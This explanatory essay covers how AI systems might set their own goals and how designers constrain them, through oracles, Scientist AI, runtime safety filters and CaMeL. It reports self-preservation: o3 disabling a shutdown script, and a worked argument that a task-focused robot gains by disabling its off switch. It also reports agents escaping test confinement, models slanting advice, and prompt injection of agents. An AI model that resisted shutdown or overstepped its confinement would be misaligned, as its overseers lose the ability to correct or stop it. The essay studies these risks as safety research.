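ACE's goals come from its three imperatives: reduce suffering, increase prosperity and increase understanding "in the universe". Shapiro and colleagues avoided the words "minimise" and "maximise" to leave room for trade-offs. They think attempts to define an AI's final goal mathematically tend to fail, and cite the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. They also reject Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which in their view give a robot no motive to act on its own.

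LeCun's design has drives instead, in the fixed part of its cost module. He suggests that a full battery, contact with people or a new situation could each lower the cost.

A system can also find goals by exploring. *Intrinsic motivation* is a learning signal that the system generates itself, such as novelty or progress, instead of an external reward. The drive towards new situations that LeCun proposes is one example. A 2022 survey by Cédric Colas and colleagues uses the term *autotelic*, from the Greek words for "self" and "end", for agents that also represent, generate and learn to achieve their own goals.

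| Source of goals | Fixed by the designer | Worked out by the system | Possible result in a household robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Imperatives in words | What they imply in a given situation | Carries the shopping for an owner with a bad back |
| Drives | A formula for cost | Which states would lower the cost | Goes to the charger before the battery runs out |
| Exploration | A rule for valuing practice | Which goals are worth practising | Practises opening drawers because it is getting better at it |

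The designer fixes something in every case, so none of these systems sets its goals from nothing. People don't either, since evolution gave them hunger and curiosity.

### Practising where success is changing

An agent that picks its own goals can easily waste time on goals it has already mastered or on impossible ones, and it learns little from either. Novelty is also an unreliable guide. A robot that seeks it might watch television static forever, because every frame is new even though there is nothing to learn.

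Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, use *learning progress*, the change in an agent's ability to achieve a goal. The agent would ideally practise whatever it is about to improve at most, but it can't know this in advance, so it uses recent progress as a guess:

progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

C(g) is the agent's estimated chance of achieving goal g. The agent chooses each goal in proportion to its progress. Suppose a robot has three goals:

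| Goal | Earlier success | Success now | Progress | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 5% |
| Open a drawer | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 95% |
| Thread a needle | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0% |

The robot spends nearly all its time on the drawer. Once it can open the drawer reliably, its progress there falls towards zero and the robot moves on. The formula measures only the size of the change, so if success with the drawer later fell from 0.50 to 0.30, the robot would practise it again.

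Under this rule alone, the robot would never learn that it had become able to thread a needle. MAGELLAN therefore picks all goals at random at the start of training and 20 per cent of them at random later on. The needle then gets about 7 per cent of the practice and the drawer about 83 per cent.

An agent with thousands of goals can't keep testing itself on each one. MAGELLAN trains a language model to predict the agent's success from the wording of a goal and the objects present. The model represents similar goals in similar ways, so success at growing one plant also raises its estimate for growing others.

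Gaven and colleagues tested this in a text game with 25,000 goals, from picking things up to growing plants and animals. About 80 per cent of the goals were impossible, such as growing a lion in a scene without the water needed to grow plants first. Only 0.1 per cent involved growing carnivores, the hardest kind. The agent, a small language model with 248 million parameters, practised for 500,000 episodes. With MAGELLAN, it reached a success rate of at least 90 per cent in every category. It didn't reach that rate when it chose goals at random or tracked its progress on each goal separately. It learned faster than with MAGELLAN when experts had grouped the goals, partly because they had put all the impossible ones together.

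These results show that learning progress can organise practice well, but the agent chose from goals the researchers had written and never invented any. The researchers also decided that it should value progress. Gaven and colleagues advise against extending the findings to open-ended learning in the real world.

### What language models choose

Instead of using the formula, a designer could ask a language model which goals are worth pursuing, since its training text includes so much about what people find interesting. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. On each of 144 turns, a player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe, which had either two or four ingredients. The game ended with a surprise test on all the potions.

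People chose the right ingredients on 40 per cent of turns during the game and 64 per cent in the test. They typically learned several recipes and then practised them by switching between potions, although they got no extra reward for learning any. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game, but their scores dropped considerably in the test because they had found one recipe that worked and kept repeating it. An agent guided by learning progress would have moved on to another potion, because its success with the first could not improve.

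Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more like people and scored almost perfectly on the potions it had been free to practise, so the results are hard to attribute to language models in general. GPT-5 had otherwise run with minimal reasoning. When it was asked to reason step by step, its score dropped less in the test, but its choice of goals hardly changed. Newer models may choose differently.

Other experiments give a model no goals to choose from. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each with no task. An agent could only store notes and send messages to a human operator. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's closing note from one cycle became the starting point for the next.

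In seven of the 18 runs, the agent started a project. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 began with ant colonies, devised a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave warnings as well as trails, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, but found four bugs by working through the code. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. In one of these, Gemini wrongly predicted its first action in the next cycle. In the other seven runs, the agent reflected philosophically on its own nature. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophical reflections.

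Amiri Golilarz and colleagues claim that current AI can't generate goals and never acts without instructions. Szeider's runs count against the first claim, since o3 studied ants without being asked to. They don't contradict the second, because Szeider had told the agents that they were designed for continuous exploration and had to choose what to explore. He thinks the agents' habits probably come from training data.

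In a much larger study, agents mostly read the records they were given and did nothing more. For *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models folders of realistic records from imaginary public services, such as a hospital's staffing tables. The records contained problems that an agent could have fixed, such as overdue reviews. In 1,800 runs, the instructions were as open as "Do what you want." The agents read the records in 97 per cent of these runs, but produced a file or set themselves a task in only 19 per cent. When asked for a summary of the files, they produced something in 86 per cent of runs.

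The models again differed widely. Apertus-8B produced something in 90 per cent of open-ended runs and Gemma 3 in none, though over half of Apertus's runs yielded only boilerplate. In about a third of open-ended runs, the agent said it needed an instruction. It could not ask a user questions, so some of this inaction may have been sensible caution. The models were also mostly smaller or older than Szeider's, which could partly explain why the two studies' results differed.

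Longer experiments haven't clearly done better. *OpenLife* (2026) describes agents that chatted on the messaging service Discord and could also act unprompted. They mainly reacted to messages, and as more agents joined, they reacted more to one another, while self-initiated activity stayed low. *GenericAgent* (2026) reports an overnight session in which an agent picked its own maintenance jobs after its user had been away for 30 minutes. It chose from built-in routines, under a policy that ruled out payments, publishing and destructive changes. The agent therefore had useful executive autonomy but only a little freedom over its goals.

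### Whether readable principles make self-direction safe

ACE's designers, Shapiro and colleagues, think a constitution in plain language makes a self-directed system governable because people can compare the system's conduct with the text. They also expect language models to follow the spirit of a principle as well as its wording, because the models are trained on so much text about rights and suffering.

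People who can read a system's principles may still be unable to predict how it will apply them. "Reduce suffering in the universe" might lead one model to support hospitals and another to conclude that most wild animals would be better off unborn. The three imperatives have no order of priority, so a model has to weigh them itself. If Jeeves's owner smokes, hiding the cigarettes might reduce suffering, but it would also interfere with the owner's freedom. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights wouldn't resolve this conflict, because Shapiro and colleagues recommend that the imperatives override it, partly to avoid putting human needs above nature's. They also report that subtle differences in wording have a large effect on language models, and if that is right, people can't judge a constitution just by reading it.

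Defenders can reply that no constitution settles every case and that countries rely on courts to interpret theirs. Shapiro and colleagues recommend that several models make moral judgements together, so that one model's bias doesn't decide the outcome. This works best if the models make different mistakes, but models trained on similar text may make the same ones. The alternatives also have problems. A cost formula leaves less to interpretation, but if the designer forgets to include privacy, nothing in the formula makes the system protect it. Learning progress has no moral content, so a robot could pursue it by learning to pick locks.

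Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argue more generally that most final goals give a capable planner reasons to stay switched on, acquire resources and prevent changes to its goals, because each of these makes success more likely. Suppose a robot has a 90 per cent chance of finishing its task if it keeps running, and a 10 per cent chance that someone switches it off first. Its overall chance of finishing is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. Disabling the switch raises this to 90 per cent, so a robot whose only goal is to finish has a reason to disable it, whatever the task is.

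In Castelfranchi's terms, staying switched on is a goal that the robot discovers by reasoning, much as STRIPS derived that Shakey had to enter the next room before it could push the box. The argument applies even if a person chose the final goal, so limiting a system to executive autonomy wouldn't remove the danger. But the danger also depends on the size of the goal. A robot that only has to fetch a cup gains almost nothing from more money or computing power, whereas one that has to reduce suffering in the universe could always use more, because there will always be more suffering to reduce.

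Anthony Zador and LeCun replied in 2019 that animals want to survive because they evolved, and that machines have no such instinct unless someone builds it in. That doesn't answer the argument, because the robot in the example has no survival instinct and disables the switch only to finish its task. A better reply is that finishing the task is the robot's only goal in the example. If the robot also gives enough weight to obeying an order to stop, disabling the switch becomes a worse option than leaving it alone. ACE's constitution could include a principle like this, although its three imperatives don't. Safety would then depend on the system giving that principle enough weight in every situation, including ones its designers never thought of.

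None of Szeider's agents asked for more capabilities or tried to continue after its session ended, but they had few means of doing either and no task that a shutdown would have interrupted. Kozachek and Srivastava found that agents rarely tested the limits of their environment, and that when they did, they were mostly reasoning about software they weren't allowed to load.

In 2025, Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled the shutdown script so that it could continue. In the first tests, it did this much less often, but still occasionally, when told to allow the shutdown. Omohundro predicted this behaviour, though training that rewards finished tasks could produce it without any reasoning about the value of staying on.

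These experiments tested particular models for short periods. Nobody appears to have tested whether ACE's three imperatives make an agent more or less likely to accept a shutdown. Nor does anyone appear to have compared principles, drives and learning progress by running the same agent with each. Some researchers would rather avoid the problem by building systems that have no goals in the world.

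## Whether a system that thinks but cannot act is safe

A system with no goals in the world would have no reason to disable its off switch. An older proposal removes the actuators instead, so the system can only answer questions and people decide what to do with the answers. A surgical controller that only suggests movements to a surgeon would be a narrow example. A system that can answer questions about anything, including how to influence the people who run it, is a harder case.

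### Oracles, tools and services

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), the Oxford researchers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined *oracle AI*, a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. They assumed that an oracle might be far more intelligent than people and have flawed goals, so they looked for ways to contain it, such as isolating its hardware and resetting it between questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

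Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed *tool AI* in an essay the same year. His example was Google Maps, which displays a route and lets the driver decide whether to follow it. A tool calculates which action would best achieve some result, then shows the user that action, its likely effects and the alternatives. An agent does the same calculation, then carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that even a very capable system could stop after showing its results.

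Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) questions whether advanced AI has to be a single system. He describes many separate services, each doing a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. One service might propose designs for a bridge, another might look for faults in them, and people would choose one. Drexler doesn't rule out services with actuators. His services are meant to be safer mainly because each has a narrow job and none has a long-term goal of its own.

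*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes *Scientist AI*, a design meant to remove an AI's goals as well as most of its means of acting. The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain a set of observations and estimates how probable each theory is. An inference machine then uses the theories to estimate the probability of a possible answer Y given a question X.

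Suppose someone asks whether a drug will help a patient. The world model gives a probability of 0.6 to a theory on which the drug works nine times out of ten, and 0.4 to a theory on which it works four times out of ten. The answer is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.70. The system keeps no memory of the exchange, so the same question would get the same answer.

### What each kind of absence prevents

Bengio and his co-authors say that agency depends on intelligence, on *affordances*, the range of things a system can do in the world, and on *goal-directedness*, a preference for some outcomes over others, such as a chess program's preference for winning. A network trained only to estimate how likely it is that a photograph shows a cat has no such preference. They claim that removing any one of the three would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. Scientist AI limits affordances and is also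 meant to have no goals, so that one precaution is left if the other fails.

The two precautions deal with different risks:

| Risk | Removing actuators | Removing goals |
|---|---|---|
| The system takes a harmful action itself | Prevents it while confinement holds | Prevents deliberate harm but not accidents |
| It slants its answers to bring about some outcome | Doesn't prevent it | Prevents it |
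| It gives an honest but wrong answer and someone acts on it | Doesn't prevent it | Doesn't prevent it |
| Someone uses a correct answer to do harm | Doesn't prevent it | Doesn't prevent it |
| Someone connects it to actuators later | Protection ends | It has no goals of its own but can serve the user's |

An oracle might acquire the goal of getting more computing power. If a hospital asked it how to shorten waiting lists, it could recommend buying many servers and, if the hospital agreed, achieve its goal without an actuator. A program that deletes old files every night has no goals in this sense, but it can still delete the wrong files. In 2026, developers reported that agents under test had reached live systems outside the test environment, so people have to verify confinement rather than assume it from a design.

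### Training a system to have no stake in the outcome

Checking whether a system has actuators is easier than checking whether it has goals. Developers first train language models on text written by people who have goals, then reward the models for answers that users like. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that the first stage can teach a model to imitate human drives, and that the second can teach it to choose answers for their effects. They propose changing both stages.

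The first change is to the training data. Most text would be labeled as something a particular person wrote, and only measurements, proofs and the like would be labeled as facts. The system would have to estimate whether a claim is true, treating its truth as one possible reason someone wrote it. A story in which a robot begs not to be switched off would be evidence about its author and what readers enjoy. The system would have to explain why someone wrote the story, and wouldn't learn to continue it in the robot's voice.

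The other change is to make training *consequence-invariant*, which means that nothing in it rewards a system for what happens after people receive its answers. Developers couldn't even choose between two saved versions by comparing their results in use. They could add later events to the data for a future system, but only as ordinary observations. The system can still learn to predict the consequences of answers, including its own.

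Bengio and his co-authors give a mathematical argument that this kind of training would rarely produce a dangerous predictor, which they define as one that raises the odds of some specified disaster above a limit, even with a check that withholds risky answers. The result is

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up among untrained networks with about the same error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

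The proof takes only a few lines if we assume that C has some limit. Showing that C and R are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either directly. They expect C to be small because training gives no reward for causing harm, and R to be small because a serious disaster would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires 100 misjudged replies per user, or 10,000 in total. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

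This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. Real networks' errors are often related. A predictor that had wrongly learned that emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless might make most of the 10,000 errors for that one reason, so R could be vastly larger than in the example. Experiments could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them wouldn't prove that R is small.

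A goal might also enter the system through its theories. The best explanation of the data could in principle include a hidden agent with its own aims, and the system would then predict whatever suited that agent. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that such theories take longer to describe and that the system gives them a lower starting probability, which halves with each extra bit of description. They also said that the problem needs more research.

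Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea. Reports of its initial funding range from $30 million in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* to $40 million in Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. According to TRT World, the plan was to demonstrate the method on open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading models.

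LawZero doesn't appear to have published any test of a working Scientist AI. In November 2026, Be Giant still described the system as being built. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, which announced the mathematical argument in July 2026, proposes experiments but reports no results. The paper containing that argument sets out requirements for turning ordinary text into labelled records, but not a complete procedure.

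On its research page, LawZero describes a study of existing language models in which researchers blocked or added noise to part of a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could tell which sentence was affected, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use similar disturbances in training, so the result raises the question of whether a model could detect that it is being trained. The study isn't evidence about whether Scientist AI would work.

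### Influence through words alone

The oldest objection to oracles is that an answer is itself an action, because people act on it. Bengio and colleagues accept this, noting that even an AI confined to a computer can affect the world through its operators, and that much of a chief executive's work could be done over the internet.

How much an AI could achieve this way depends partly on how persuasive it is. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The systems in these experiments were told to persuade, so the results don't show that a system asked for a forecast would try to persuade anyone. But they make it hard to argue that a system with bad goals would be harmless if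 it could only talk.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested whether language models use their words strategically when their interests differ from the listener's. The benchmark uses a standard model from economics in which an adviser knows a number and the listener makes a decision based on the adviser's message. The adviser prefers a decision that is higher than the right one by a fixed amount. In theory, the adviser should reveal only a range that contains the number. Eight language models played the adviser in 39,569 calls.

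Without guidance, the models added their bias to the number. An adviser with a bias of 10 would report 40 as 50. A listener who knows the bias can subtract 10 and recover the truth, but one who doesn't will be misled. When the prompt gave the number of ranges the theory called for, the reasoning models could work out the exact ranges, and the strongest used them in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages. The other models never did. Being vague usually made the adviser worse off in this test, because the listener had already learned to correct for its bias. The results therefore don't show what the models would do if vagueness helped the adviser.

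Bengio and his co-authors reply that an answer can influence events without being chosen for its influence. A weather forecast affects how many people carry umbrellas, but the forecaster doesn't choose it to sell umbrellas. They try to make this precise with an example in which a number moves up or down by one at each step, and predicting a move makes it more likely. To steer the number to 7 from either side, a predictor has to treat 7 differently from −7. Their consequence-invariance condition rules this out because up and down are mirror images in the example, but it would still allow a predictor to hold the number at 0. How well the condition protects against a real disaster therefore depends on whether the disaster has a comparable mirror image, a question they leave for future work.

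### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can also change the event it predicts. Suppose a regulator asks an oracle how likely a bank is to fail this year and publishes the answer. A forecast of 10 per cent could be accurate because it would keep customers calm, but so could a forecast of 98 per cent, because it would make them rush to withdraw their money.

But an oracle rewarded for accuracy may do better with the alarming forecast. Forecasts are commonly scored by their squared error, where lower is better. For an accurate forecast of probability p, this error averages p × (1 − p), which is 0.09 for the calm forecast and about 0.02 for the alarming one. The oracle therefore gets a better score by ruining the bank, although nobody gave it a goal involving banks.

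Stuart Armstrong's *counterfactual oracle*, which he described with Xavier O'Rorke in 2017, is designed to remove this incentive. After the oracle answers, a random process decides whether anyone will see the answer. In 1 per cent of cases, say, a program seals the answer, waits until the end of the year and scores it against what happened. In the other 99 per cent, people read the answer and the oracle's score doesn't depend on it. The oracle therefore scores best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads the forecast. If the bank would then have a 10 per cent chance of failing, the best answer is 10 per cent.

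One drawback of this design is that the regulator learns what would happen without the forecast, which may differ from what happens after publication. At that rate only one question in a hundred produces a score, and someone must eventually be able to check the answer. The design also removes the reward for influencing events, but forecasts can still influence them. If the bank's chance of failing without a forecast were 40 per cent, an honest forecast of 40 per cent could still start a panic.

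In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested a similar idea for Scientist AI, without the lottery. They would ask the system for the probability of an event on the assumption that its answer gets deleted. This works only if the assumption is consistent with the data. If the system gives the assumption a probability of zero, the question has no well-defined answer and any number would satisfy the training objective, so they suggested that the system reject such questions.

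Their 2026 paper adds another method, in which the system predicts what would follow from publishing each possible forecast. A separate program then picks among the accurate forecasts using a written rule, such as choosing the one least likely to cause harm. For the bank, this rule would select the forecast of 10 per cent. People can read and criticise the rule, unlike a choice hidden inside a network, but whoever writes it decides which of two accurate forecasts the public gets.

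### Pressure to add the actuators back

Even if a system without actuators is safe, people may prefer one that has them, as the writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). An agent can act without waiting for a person. Gwern also thought that agents would become more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run or what to compute next learns more from the same resources.

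Experiments with software agents support parts of this argument. The web agents that Shen and colleagues trained did better as they learned to take more actions and gather information, and nobody could pass ARC-AGI-3 without trying moves to discover the rules. Having a person approve and run each action also causes delay. If a coding task needs 300 tool calls and each takes the person 20 seconds, the person spends 100 minutes on work that an agent could do alone.

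Companies have mostly chosen agents. Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported in June 2025 that OpenAI, Google and others were investing heavily in them to create virtual employees. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio acknowledges this, and attributes it to the prospect of immediate profit and lower costs.

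Bengio told Time that people can get the benefits of AI without agents. His main example is scientific research, where a Scientist AI could rank possible experiments by how much each is expected to reduce its uncertainty about which theory is right, and people would decide which to run. This could work well for a drug trial that lasts a year, because a day spent considering the system's advice hardly matters. A company that wrote software this way would be at a serious disadvantage, because the next experiment takes only a second. Drexler's services might compete better, because a service can have just enough access to finish its task, but that access removes some of the protection of having no actuators.

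Competition makes companies less likely to rely on oracles voluntarily, but that isn't evidence that oracles are unsafe. Bengio and colleagues think only global coordination can solve the problem of competition, and they hope countries will find it easier to agree on limits if safer systems provide most of the benefits. In a later CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio called on companies, governments and AI researchers to stop developing ever more capable systems.

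A user can also turn a question-answering system into an agent with just a loop like the Codex harness. In this loop, a short program repeatedly prompts the system for what an agent with a certain goal would do next, then carries out the answer. The system may have no goals or memory of its own, but the program supplies both. The mathematical argument for Scientist AI covers only the predictor and leaves the safety of agents built on it to later work.

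Some of the danger comes from what people ask the program to do. If a person asks for the plan most likely to make a company dominate its market, that plan may include instrumental goals such as acquiring resources or avoiding oversight. Bengio and colleagues accept that such risks could return when people ask for plans, even if the program was trained without rewards. Karnofsky's tool would show the user the plan's predicted effects, which helps if the harmful step is easy to recognise. But a busy manager could approve a plan with thousands of steps without noticing the harmful one.

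"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" proposes using a second copy of Scientist AI to block questions and answers that are too likely to lead to harm, along with security around the system and laws on its use. A company that runs the system on its own computers can enforce this check, but anyone who obtains the model's weights can leave it out and write their own loop to turn the model's answers into actions.

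## Checks between the plan and the action

Designers of systems that do act can still use the boundary between deliberation and actuators. They keep the actuators but put a check at the boundary, which a plan or command has to pass before it takes effect. Four mechanisms show the range of possibilities:

| Mechanism | What it examines | When it runs | What it does about a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
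| Simplex | The machine's state | Many times a second | Hands control to a simple backup |
| Control barrier filter | The state and each command | Many times a second | Changes the command as little as possible |
| Plan check | The steps of a plan | Before the first step | Rejects or edits the plan, or asks a person |
| CaMeL | Where the data in each tool call came from | Before each tool call | Blocks the call or asks the user |

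Simplex and barrier filters work with any controller, including a single network without a planner. Plan checks and CaMeL need a plan that another program can read. Cognition-first designs already produce one, but a network that turns images directly into movements does not.

### Switching to a simple backup

The computer scientist Lui Sha explained the reasoning behind Simplex in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller may perform better than a simple one, but engineers can't test it in every situation, whereas they can analyse the simple one thoroughly. Simplex lets the complex controller run the machine until the simple one would soon be unable to recover it. A small decision program then hands control to the simple one. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the older control laws of the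 747.

Simplex is an early form of runtime assurance, in which a separate, simpler mechanism monitors a complex controller and overrides it when a safety limit is near. The decision program only has to compare the machine's state with the states from which the backup controller can recover, so it doesn't need to work out why the complex controller is bringing the machine close to the limit.

The difficult part is switching early enough. Suppose a delivery robot is driving towards a wall at 2 metres a second, and its backup controller brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The robot needs v²/2a, or 2 metres, to stop. If the decision program checks ten times a second, the robot can travel 20 centimetres between checks, so the switch has to happen with at least 2.2 metres left. If it happens at 1.5 metres, the robot hits the wall at 1 metre a second, even though the backup controller brakes as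 designed.

Simplex also requires a safe fallback action. A wheeled robot can usually stop, but a humanoid that cuts power to its legs falls over, and a car that stops in the fast lane may cause a crash.

### Correcting a command

A control barrier filter leaves the main controller in charge and alters only the commands that would break a limit. Aaron Ames and other control engineers developed the modern version in the 2010s. The designer chooses a quantity h that is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the limit. The filter then enforces

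rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α sets how quickly the machine may approach the limit. If h is the distance d to a wall, driving towards the wall at speed v reduces h at the rate v, so the rule becomes v ≤ α × d.

If α is 2 per second, the approach speed in metres per second must not exceed twice the distance left in metres. At 0.5 metres from the wall, the limit is 1.0 metre per second, so the filter reduces a planner's request for 1.5 to 1.0. It doesn't change a request for 0.6 or any request to drive away from the wall.

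As the robot gets closer, the permitted speed falls, so in theory the robot never reaches the wall. But if it holds the 1.0 command for a full second, it would travel a whole metre with only half a metre available. The filter approved a safe speed for that moment, and the moment passed. The result therefore depends on how often the filter recalculates the limit:

| Time between checks | Distance left after 1 second |
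|---|---|
| 1 second | None; the robot hits the wall after half a second |
| 0.5 seconds | None; the robot just reaches the wall |
| 0.1 seconds | 5.4 cm |
| 0.005 seconds | 6.7 cm |

Each interval of length T multiplies the distance by (1 − αT), so T has to be shorter than 1/α, which is half a second here. Delays in the sensors and motors lower this limit further. The filter therefore has to run at the speed of the controller, and a language model that takes several seconds to answer is too slow to serve as the filter.

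The calculation also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. At a distance of 1 metre the rule permits 2 metres a second, but the delivery robot needs 2 metres to stop from that speed, so its designer would have to include the braking distance in h. If someone 0.4 metres away walks towards the robot at 1 metre a second, the rule lets the gap close at only 0.8 metres a second. The robot must then back away at 0.2 metres a second, and if there is a wall behind it, no command satisfies the rule.

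### Checking a plan against written rules

A robot can leave a sharp knife within a child's reach using only slow, smooth movements that pass every check on speed and distance, so something has to examine the plan as a whole. Conversely, a check on wording doesn't establish whether a movement respects the robot's mechanics or its surroundings, as Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety. A household robot therefore needs checks on both its plans and its movements.

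One way to check a plan for danger is to extend the action descriptions that Shakey's planner used. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, give some actions an extra effect that raises a danger counter under certain conditions. For example, putting a knife on a table raises the counter if a child is near the table. Putting the knife in a drawer and closing it achieves the same goal without raising the counter. A program steps through the plan, updates its record of the world after each action, and classifies the plan as unsafe if the counter ends above zero. The program always produces the same result for the same plan, but someone has to write down each danger beforehand.

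*SafeMind* (2025) sorts safety rules into three types. A *factual* rule must hold at every step, such as never running a blade while a hand is inside the machine. A *causal* rule fixes an order, such as releasing the pressure in a cooker before opening it. A *temporal* rule sets a time window, such as turning off the stove within two steps. A plan to turn on the stove, chop the vegetables and then fill the pot breaks a causal rule that the pot must be full before the stove is turned on, because filling is step 3 and turning on the stove is step 1.

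*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme in which the agent can only suggest an action, and a separate layer allows it, modifies it, refuses it or refers it to a person. Each skill has a description of its preconditions, its risk level and whether the robot can undo it. The rules can vary with the setting, so a movement that is fine in simulation may need approval when people are in the room. The paper cites an earlier system, RoboGuard, which checks plans before execution and reportedly cut the share of unsafe plans that robots carried out from 92 per cent to below 2.5 per cent.

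### Fixing a software agent's plan in advance

Software agents read web pages, emails and files written by strangers, and a language model can mistake text in them for instructions from its user. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich address this with CaMeL, a system that settles the plan before the agent reads any of that material.

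Suppose a user asks an agent to send the minutes of the last meeting to whoever chaired it. One language model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the minutes, extract the chair's address, and send the file. A second model reads the minutes to extract the address, but it can't call tools. Nothing in the minutes can add a step to the program, because the first model finished writing it before the second model read them.

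The minutes can still affect the address, so CaMeL runs the program in an interpreter that records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks this record against a set of rules. A rule might let the agent send the minutes to people who already have access to them, but require it to ask the user before sending them to anyone else.

This protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as handling email and booking travel, an agent completed 77 per cent of the tasks with CaMeL and 84 per cent without it. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. Someone also has to write the rules, and users who receive too many approval requests may start to approve them without reading them.

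Part of the drawback comes from planning ahead. The web agents that Erdogan and colleagues tested did much better when the planner made a new plan after every action, using what the agent had just read. CaMeL deliberately gives up most of that freedom to replan. Its program can contain conditions and loops, but if the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list that a colleague emailed, no plan made before reading the email can include those steps. The guarantee also covers only outside interference, so if the first model misinterprets the user's request, CaMeL will still run the wrong program.

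### How safe robot plans are

Zhang and colleagues tested 23 language models on DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 planning tasks with hidden dangers. They gave each model a description of the situation, the available actions and the goal, but not the rules about danger. The model had to infer, for example, that a knife on a table might hurt a nearby child. The main comparison used 1,044 of the harder tasks.

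Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a workable plan on 0.4 per cent of the tasks, but its plans were dangerous on more than 28 per cent. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting did best on safety, but nearly one in five of its workable plans triggered a danger. Among 18 open models with between 3 billion and 671 billion parameters, the share of workable plans ranged from 0.4 to 99.3 per cent. The share of plans that avoided danger, whether or not they would have worked, ranged only from 38 to 57 per cent.

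The group found that a simple product fits the results closely:

safe and workable = workable × avoids danger

If a model makes workable plans for half the tasks and avoids danger in half, about a quarter of its plans are both safe and workable, and another quarter are workable but dangerous. If its planning becomes perfect while its awareness of danger stays the same, both shares double. The better planner is more useful but also carries out more harmful plans. Newer models may avoid danger more often, since three of the proprietary reasoning models in the test did so in 71 to 81 per cent of cases.

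*SafeMind* tests agents with pictures as well as words. Its 5,558 samples include instructions that are dangerous in themselves and otherwise harmless ones that are dangerous in the scene shown, such as turning on a microwave with a cat inside. Other samples ask for several tasks that are safe only in a certain order, or state a safety rule. The paper compares five existing agent designs, run on GPT-4o, with SafeMindAgent, a planner and executor with added checks on the task, the plan and the final actions.

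| Agent | Followed the safety rules (%) | Completed the task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ProgPrompt | 27.8 | 91.8 |
| MLDT | 28.7 | 80.9 |
| LLM-Planner | 34.2 | 93.0 |
| Plan-and-Act | 46.1 | 93.7 |
| ReAct | 47.4 | 87.1 |
| SafeMindAgent | 71.9 | 93.8 |

Plan-and-Act separates the planner from the executor, while ReAct uses one model for both. Their safety scores were almost the same, so separation alone did not improve safety here. The checks seem to have improved it, and the score rose each time the group added one.

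Separation also caused a timing problem. All the agents did worst on temporal rules, and the group found that this weakness was greatest in designs with a separate planner. For example, a rule may require the robot to add oil within two steps of lighting the stove. The planner's plan meets the rule, but the executor turns each step into several actions, so the robot adds the oil too late. The final check on actions is meant to catch such violations.

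These results probably overstate how safe SafeMindAgent is. Its database of 300 safety rules came from 300 of the benchmark's own tasks. The group left those tasks out of the test, but the same process produced the tasks that remained. The pictures were synthetic, and a language model judged the results. Even with this help, SafeMindAgent behaved safely on only 58 per cent of the plainly dangerous instructions.

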